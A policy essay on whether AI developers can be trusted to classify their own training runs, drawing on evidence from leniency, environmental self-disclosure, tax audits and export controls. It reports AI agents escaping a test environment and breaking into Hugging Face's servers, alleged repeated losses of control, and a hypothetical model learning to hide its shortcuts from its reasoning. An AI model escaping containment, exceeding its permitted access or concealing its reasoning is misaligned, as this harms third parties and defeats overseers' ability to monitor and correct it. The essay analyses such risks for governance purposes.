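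Cartel discoveries in the United States roughly followed this pattern. Miller estimated that leniency raised the cartel detection rate by 62% and lowered the formation rate by 59%. These figures depend on a model of how cartels start and end. A later fall in discoveries could also mean that the surviving cartels had learned to hide better, which the data cannot fully rule out.

The European evidence that leniency deters cartels is weaker. Brenner (2009), in *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program*, found that the European Commission's investigations became about a year and a half shorter after it introduced leniency in 1996, but found little sign that cartels became less stable. The early European programme gave companies less certainty about their reward, which may explain part of the difference.

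*Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012) found in a laboratory experiment that leniency discouraged people from forming cartels but made the cartels that survived more stable. Prices fell only when the experimenters also paid people to report.

Cartel leniency shows that a self-reporting programme can uncover serious violations, but it works partly because each cartel member fears that another will confess first. A company that misclassifies its own goods has no such partner, so a similar reduction in penalties would put less pressure on it to report. An employee or supplier who knows about the violation could provide some of that pressure, especially if the law rewards people who report.

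### Whether companies improve after disclosing

The best evidence that disclosure leads to better conduct comes from *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), which found that companies that voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved both their regulatory compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile moved inspections and other enforcement away from these companies, and Toffel and Short conclude that the companies deserved this relief.

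The compliance result needs some caution because a regulator that inspects a company less often will also record fewer of its violations. If inspections fall by four-fifths and the company behaves as before, its recorded violations will fall by about four-fifths. The improvement in environmental performance is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on inspectors catching violations.

Companies also chose whether to disclose. A company that has just hired a capable environmental manager may both report its old violations and run its plants better, and it might have improved without any programme. The result therefore supports treating disclosure as a sign that a company is trying to comply. It is weaker evidence that a regulator could improve a reluctant company's compliance by persuading it to disclose.

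### Fewer inspections for disclosers

Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, measured how far inspections fell after disclosure. The study covers about 631,000 American facilities under hazardous-waste rules, 325 of which belonged to companies or other organisations that disclosed a violation in 2001. It examines which facilities inspectors visited in 2002.

Facilities that expect an inspection are more likely to disclose, which would bias a simple comparison of those that disclose with those that do not. Stafford therefore estimated the chances of disclosure and inspection together. To separate the two, she used state laws that protect disclosers from civil penalties, because these laws make disclosure more attractive but should not affect whom inspectors visit.

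| | All facilities | No detected violation, 1997–2001 | At least one detected violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of facilities | 630,862 | 601,702 | 29,160 |
| Chance of inspection without disclosure | 1.87% | 1.57% | 15.33% |
| Chance of inspection after disclosure | 0.04% | 0.12% | 0.08% |

The percentages describe a typical facility in each group. Averaged over all facilities, disclosure reduced the chance of inspection by about four-fifths. A facility with a poor record gained most, because one disclosure gave it much the same chance of inspection as a facility with a good record.

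The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain because so few facilities disclosed. When Stafford repeated the analysis on about 35,000 large producers of hazardous waste, the effect was almost as big but the evidence was weaker. The method would also fail if states with generous disclosure laws inspected less for other reasons, although she found no sign of this.

Such a large reduction could tempt a company to disclose a trivial violation and then commit a worse one during what Stafford calls an "enforcement holiday". In the earlier AI example, staying silent cost the developer $50 million on average. If the regulator rewarded a minor disclosure by cutting the chance of detection by four-fifths, the average cost of the developer's next hidden violation would fall to $10 million.

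In 2001, Stafford considered the practical danger small because only five in every 10,000 facilities disclosed anything, and inspectors had not visited 89% of facilities in the previous five years anyway. A regulator overseeing a few dozen AI developers would have more reason to worry.

Inspections also improve conduct directly, so withdrawing them loses that benefit even when nobody is exploiting the programme. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, found that American manufacturing plants cut their air emissions by 15% on average after an inspection under the Clean Air Act. A regulator could keep some of this benefit by keeping disclosers in the pool for random audits and excusing them only from targeted ones.

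### Whether disclosure depends on inspections

Researchers disagree about whether inspections lead companies to disclose. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) compiled comprehensive data on the Audit Policy and found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement. Immunity from prosecution for disclosed violations also made disclosure more likely.

Stafford's results mostly agree. Facilities that inspectors had visited in more of the previous five years were more likely to disclose, and those they had not visited at all in that period were less likely. An inspection in 2001 made no clear difference to disclosure that year. Large producers of hazardous waste were much more likely than the typical facility to be inspected and to disclose a violation. They also have more opportunities to break the rules, and the facilities that had a violation to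 disclose cannot be identified from the data.

*Corporate self policing and the environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy, and concluded that agencies can do relatively little to encourage it. Its comparison group may explain much of this result. All 551 companies that had not disclosed were known violators, and many had presumably been caught by inspectors. So even if inspections prompt disclosure across the economy, they could be just as common in this group as among the companies that disclosed. But every company in the study had a violation it could have reported, which is an advantage over Stafford's sample.

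On balance, the evidence suggests that inspections encourage disclosure, but the American programme was too small to replace them. Inspectors found violations at roughly a third of the hazardous-waste facilities they visited in 2001. They visited the riskier ones, but even if the rate across all facilities was only a tenth as high, about 21,000 facilities would have been in violation, and the 325 that disclosed would be less than 2% of them.

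More generous terms can bring in more disclosures without reducing pollution. In Stafford's data, state laws granting immunity increased disclosure, while laws that only kept audit documents out of court did not. But the laws protecting documents tended to reduce toxic pollution, and sweeping immunity tended to increase it because companies had less reason to prevent violations.

### Income that the tax authority can see

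Evidence about the threat of inspection is stronger in tax, because researchers have been able to assign audits at random. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income-tax filers. The tax authorities thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and audited no one in the other half. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

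Danish employers, banks and pension funds report most income directly to the tax authority. People hardly ever evaded tax on this income, so evasion was modest overall, but they evaded a substantial share of the tax on income that only they reported, such as earnings from self-employment. A 2010 working-paper version of the study estimated the evasion rates at 0.3% and 37%, respectively.

Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income that only they could report. Neither changed how much they declared of the income that third parties had already reported, since there was almost nothing left to correct. This evidence is better than that from any of the environmental studies because people were randomly assigned to receive an audit or a letter.

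The comparison between the two kinds of income is less reliable. Self-employed people may differ from employees in their attitude to tax, and their tax affairs are more complicated, so some of their errors are probably honest. The auditors will also have missed some undeclared income where no second record existed, so the true gap is probably wider than the measured one.

American figures show the same pattern in more detail. *Federal Tax Compliance Research* (Internal Revenue Service, 2022) estimated the net share of income that individuals misreported in tax years 2014 to 2016.

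| What the tax authority receives | Example | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports, with tax withheld in advance | Wages | 1% |
| Full reports, with no tax withheld | Interest and dividends | 6% |
| Partial reports | Capital gains | 15% |
| Little or nothing | Income of sole traders | 55% |

All of these people filed their own returns under the same tax law and could be penalised for a false figure. They differed mainly in how easily the authority could check the figure. For AI training, a cloud company's record of chip-hours resembles an employer's wage report, because it comes from a business with no stake in the developer's classification. The developer's own account of utilisation or of a run's purpose is closer to a sole trader's account of cash sales.

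Taxpayers also respond when hidden income becomes easier to detect. In 2008 the United States began a campaign against secret foreign bank accounts, which combined pressure on foreign banks with reduced penalties for people who came forward. Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2020), in *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, used tax records to estimate that the campaign led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth around $100 billion in total. Annual reported investment income rose by $2–4 billion.

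Most of these people began reporting their accounts without using the official disclosure programmes or admitting that they had broken the law before. The tax authority gained a more accurate picture of their current income but had to find the unpaid tax from earlier years itself. Counting only formal disclosures would therefore miss most of the campaign's effect.

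## How far the export record carries over to AI developers

Laws in the European Union and the United States already attach safety and transparency duties to the largest or riskiest AI models, and each developer judges whether its own model qualifies. The first disputes over these judgments arose in 2026. Because these laws do not forbid training, a developer that wrongly decides its model does not qualify escapes some duties. Under a pause, the same mistake might lead it to build a model that officials would have prohibited.

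### Self-classification in the first AI laws

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its general-purpose model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. The law firm Steptoe points out that the duty can arise before training ends, because developers plan their compute in advance. A developer that believes its model will stay below the threshold has nothing to report. If the Commission later learns of an unreported model, it can classify the model itself.

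The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, access models for evaluation, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act limits these fines to intentional or negligent violations, so a developer that miscounted despite taking care should not be fined.

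Another part of the Act lets companies decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. Certain sensitive uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, normally count as high-risk, but a system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A company that claims the exemption must record its reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the European Parliament and the member states kept a simplified version in the amendments of July 2026.

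The penalties for misusing this exemption depend on intent. If a national authority disagrees with the company's assessment, it sets a deadline for bringing the system into compliance and can fine the company for missing it. If the company misclassified the system to avoid the requirements, the authority can fine it immediately. A general authorization could copy this arrangement almost unchanged. Nobody knows yet how well it works, because the obligations for these systems begin only on 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

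The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days of discovering them. They do not have to tell the state how much compute they used.

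The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to these large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has some duties under the law but faces no fine under it for neglecting them. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. The exemption covers only statements, so a developer that violates its own framework after misreading it in good faith can still face a penalty. The law does not guarantee a lower penalty for developers that report their own violations.

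New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record.

| Law | What the developer decides | Who learns of a decision that the duties do not apply | Highest fine |
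|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, largest models | Whether compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP | Nobody | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | Whether the exemption applies | Users of the EU database | €15 million or 3% of turnover for most violations |
| SB 53 | Whether compute exceeds 10^26 operations and revenue exceeds $500 million | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Whether it is a large developer of a frontier model | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million |

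In the earlier example, only a fine of at least $250 million would deter a developer that stood to gain $50 million and had a 20% chance of being caught. The European maximum reaches that level for a company with turnover above about $8.3 billion. The Californian maximum is 250 times too low, unless officials can charge many violations at once.

### What is known about compliance

There is little public evidence about how well developers comply. California's Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing annual summaries of incident reports in 2027, without naming companies. The European powers are only a few months old. In the United States, federal policy relies partly on the companies themselves. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* in October 2026 that developers were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework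 laid out by President Trump.

The EU, the US and the UK still rely on developers' own compute figures. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs until the next administration revoked it in January 2025, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The order showed that a government could collect such figures, but not that they would be accurate if a developer had a reason to lie.

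The AI Office could ask a developer for its logs and recalculate the total, but that takes staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Private auditors could do some of this work. In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills setting standards for third-party audits and independent assessments of AI systems, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

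### A disputed risk classification at OpenAI

In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated its cybersecurity risk as "high" under the company's own safety framework, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. California's SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework.

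OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, and the company was confident it had complied with the law.

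The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not be sure of this, because an earlier, less advanced model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found the wording unambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI may have been right about both the rule and the model, but it is hard for outsiders to tell because the company wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the tests and judged the results. An exporter, by contrast, has to interpret a list that officials wrote. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

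A general authorization would improve on this, since the government would write the conditions. But if a condition concerned a model's abilities, the developer would still choose which tests to run and how to interpret the results. OpenAI also published its interpretation of the framework together with the finished model, so nobody outside the company could challenge that interpretation before the release.

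### How developers handle their own errors

Developers can make training errors that break no law. For example, a developer might mean to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally apply the penalty to its written reasoning too. The model might then stop mentioning its shortcuts without taking fewer of them, which would make its reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

SB 53 would probably not require the developer to report this error, because it is not in itself one of the serious incidents the law lists. Publishing it anyway would tell outsiders something about the developer's openness, but little about whether the developer would confess to an unlawful run, because it would not be risking a fine.

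In July 2026, OpenAI was slow to notice that AI agents running on its experimental models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. But it said it had learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened.

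The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents for weeks. According to the complaint, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, yet refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has yet tested these allegations, but if they are accurate, OpenAI quickly published what people outside the company already knew and was much slower to reveal the rest.

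The title page of the complaint cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Many of these incidents might not be reportable under SB 53, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Officials running a general authorization would need a much broader reporting rule, because a misclassified training run may do no visible harm until long after it ends.

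In August, OpenAI said that, by its own assessment, an unreleased model, Astra, had reached a critical cybersecurity threshold, and it paused some internal work until it could put stronger controls in place. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company also asked California to require monitoring of models during training. It had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, thought that stricter rules might be necessary but would also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

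### Whether employees can report errors

In October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides' accounts. The company said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not explain further.

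The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from the material he shared. The three also feared that the company's statements about their dismissal had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

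Outsiders cannot tell who is right. An AI company has good reasons to control what its staff send to an evaluator, because the material may include trade secrets or reveal security weaknesses. But whoever is right, an engineer who finds that a training run has exceeded its limit may hesitate to tell an auditor if colleagues were dismissed after dealing with one.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for addressing the risk of serious incidents, but only if they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act. The list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so this part of the law might not protect Korbak's communications even if his account is correct. Where the law applies, an employee needs to show only that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would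 have dismissed the employee anyway.

A general authorization could extend the list to auditors and specify which records staff may show them. This would also protect the company's secrets, because staff would no longer have to guess what they may share. Whistleblower protection is common in plans for a pause, appearing in five of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

### Why AI developers might do better than exporters

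Large training runs need expensive chips, so a regulator would oversee far fewer companies than export officials do. It could get to know each company, audit a sizeable share of the runs, and learn which kinds of estimate tend to be wrong. The leading developers also employ specialists in testing and monitoring models, whereas Bosch left compliance with US export controls to a team of two.

Training also leaves better records. An exported sensor may disappear into a foreign factory, but a training run produces logs, bills and checkpoints, usually in a data centre that inspectors can enter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software using data on power, networks and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Such software could help find runs that nobody thought to classify, but researchers have not systematically tested it against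 developers who disguise their work. Records also help only if somebody reads them, as the allegations about OpenAI's missed signs suggest.

These advantages belong mostly to the largest developers, and their largest runs would be banned or need an individual licence. A general authorization with a limit of 10^24 FLOP would also serve startups, universities and companies in other industries. Many of them could afford the pre-training in the earlier example, which cost about $1.9 million at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. A hospital group training its first large model has more in common with a first-time British licence holder than with OpenAI. The estimate that between one in ten and one in four new users will have serious failings therefore seems reasonable for these organisations, and may be too low.

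### Why the export record may be too optimistic

Officials know what a sensor can do even when an exporter misclassifies it, but a misclassified training run may produce a model with untested abilities, and anyone who obtains the model's weights can copy them. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the danger, because one bad error could outweigh hundreds of harmless ones. Most runs slightly over a cautious limit would still do little damage, but officials could not tell in advance which ones would do more.

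An AI developer could also profit much more from a violation. Bosch made about $11.4 million before tax on the sales it disclosed. If a developer expected to gain $5 billion from a restricted model and had a 20% chance of being caught, the fine would have to reach $25 billion to deter it. A fine of 3% of turnover would reach that amount only if the company's turnover were more than $800 billion.

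AI developers will have less guidance than exporters, who can consult decades of lists, official advice and past cases. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems date from 2024, but the law firm Paul, Weiss still described the Commission's classification guidelines as a draft after the amendments of July 2026. Any thresholds will also become outdated quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months, or a factor of 16 in two years. Mistakes are likely to be most common in the first years of a pause, before developers and officials have settled how the rules apply.

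Training runs also have no equivalent of customs, whose officers found 59% of the known Japanese export violations in fiscal 2024. A cloud company might catch violations on rented chips, but a developer that owns its chips can start a run without anyone else handling it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but the run in the earlier example used only 1,024. They also cite the research group Epoch AI, which could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Unless a pause came with a much better register of chips, the probability of detecting an undeclared run would be well below the 20% assumed for declared ones.

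Finally, governments may be less willing to enforce rules on AI training than export controls. A state that controls exports usually wants to catch violations because the goods might strengthen a rival, but an unlawful training run might strengthen the developer's own country. Its government could delay an audit, accept a doubtful exemption, or call a deliberate violation an honest mistake, and a foreign government would have no easy way to check. If enough states did this, others would have less reason to be strict with their own developers.

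The same problem can arise with individual licences, which a government could grant too freely. But a licence creates an official decision that other states can ask to see, whereas under a general authorization the only record may be in the developer's files. Rival states would probably insist on access to a common register and some joint audits before they trusted each other's developers to classify their own training runs.

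### Rules that would reduce the damage

Before a training run begins, the developer would file a signed classification in a register. It would record the compute estimate, the calculation behind it, any exemption claimed, and the developer's reading of any unclear rule. A senior engineer and a compliance officer would both sign it. If a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex arose later, officials could see what the developer had believed before training. The signatures would also make it easier to distinguish a mistake from a lie, especially if the engineers' own planning documents contained a different estimate.

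Auditors could draw a random sample from the register. It would also contain the total number of classifications, which British and Japanese officials lack, so the regulator could estimate an error rate per decision. The EU's database of exempted systems is a precedent for such filing. To limit paperwork, the regulator could leave very small runs out of the register, provided developers had to count related experiments together as one run.

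The definitions would have to suit this kind of record. SB 53 lists five considerations for California's Department of Technology when it reviews the law's definitions, and three of them matter here: whether developers can tell before training that a definition covers them, how complex the decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A definition based on compute does fairly well on all three. An exemption for "medical technology" is complex to apply and hard for outsiders to verify, so it should require more explanation in the signed record.

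**A safety margin.** A developer whose best estimate is exactly at the limit has about an even chance of exceeding it. Suppose that estimates are right on average and that their errors follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation equal to a share *σ* of the estimate. To keep the chance of exceeding a limit *L* to 1%, the planned compute must be no more than:

*L* / (1 + 2.33*σ*)

If *σ* is 15%, a developer subject to the limit of 10^24 FLOP should plan for at most 7.4 × 10^23. If better forecasts brought *σ* down to 5%, it could plan for 9.0 × 10^23. The regulator could therefore start with a wide margin and narrow it for developers whose past estimates were accurate.

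The margin also covers some omissions. A developer that planned 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP of pre-training and forgot 2 × 10^23 of reinforcement learning would finish at 9.4 × 10^23, still within the limit. But no reasonable margin would be enough for a developer that entered the size of its dataset and forgot that the model would train on it 164 times.

A safety margin can have different consequences from a lower limit, although one objection is that the two are the same. A developer that planned to stay below the margin but drifted into it would have to notify the regulator and recheck its figures. Only a run above the limit itself would be a violation.

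A developer that discovers a misclassification should be required to stop the run, secure the weights and send a brief notice within a day or two. The full explanation could follow later, as in export control. OpenAI's pause on some Astra work suggests that a developer can interrupt its plans when a classification changes, although the company said that its new safeguards had caused great cost and delay.

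Stopping training must not cost so much that developers avoid looking for errors. At $3 per chip-hour, leaving 1,024 chips idle costs about $74,000 a day, or just over $1 million in two weeks. The regulator could limit the loss to about $370,000 by committing to a first answer within five days. The developer could also use the chips for other permitted work while it waits.

A disclosure required by law is not truly voluntary, but the regulator should still give the reduced penalty to any developer that reports on time and the larger one to any that hides the error. It should also require checks at fixed points in the training run. Otherwise a developer could avoid the duty to report by making sure it never discovered an error.

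**Advance rulings.** A developer unsure how a rule applies could describe its plan and receive a written answer that binds the regulator if the description is accurate and complete. US exporters can already ask the Bureau of Industry and Security to classify a product. An AI regulator could publish each answer without the company's name, so that an answer about one developer's medical language model would guide others with similar plans.

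Too many requests for rulings would turn the system back into individual licensing. The regulator could restrict rulings to questions of interpretation and leave the arithmetic to the developer. If 30 of 200 runs a year raised such a question, officials would write 30 rulings, and fewer in later years as published rulings accumulated. A developer that ignored a clear published ruling would find it hard to claim an honest mistake.

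### When one error is intolerable

Audits and fines work on averages, which is little comfort if a single run could cause a disaster. Suppose that developers misclassify 20 runs a year and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to catastrophe. The annual risk is about 2%, but over ten years it grows to:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^200 ≈ 18%

The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, but any similar figure would be a strong reason to have an official check each run before it starts, because a fine cannot repair the harm and an audit may come too late. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include approval by an authority before training.

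The small number of large runs strengthens this case, because officials could review every one of 200 runs a year. If each application took one person 20 working days, a team of about 18 could handle them all. Reviewing 20,000 small experiments the same way would require about 1,800 people.

The main reply is that individual licensing still depends on self-classification, because a developer must first decide whether it needs a licence. The Japanese violations arose in a system that already required licences, and in fiscal 2024 about a third of them involved exporters that had never classified the item or had assumed it was uncontrolled. If a third of the 20 misclassified runs each year also never reached an official, about seven would go ahead even with perfect review of every application. The ten-year risk would fall from 18% to about 7%. That is a large improvement, but the remaining risk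 would come from the developers that are hardest to reach, and finding them requires audits and disclosure under either system.

Officials can't predict a model's abilities from its training plan any better than developers can. They can, however, require tests during training, security for the weights, and a stop if the results are worrying. These conditions would be hard to write in advance for every kind of run.

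A regulator can make self-classification safer by setting the limit well below the level it considers dangerous. If that level were 10^25 FLOP, a limit of 10^24 would leave a tenfold margin for miscounted compute, enough to cover most of the errors in the earlier examples. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate MIRI cites, the margin would disappear in about two years. The regulator would have to lower the limit regularly or move more runs into individual licensing. It would also have to guess where the dangerous level is, because nobody knows.

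A pause would therefore be safer if it began with individual licences for all but the smallest runs. Officials could move a type of run into the general authorization once they had reviewed enough applications to know which mistakes developers made and how much harm those mistakes could do.
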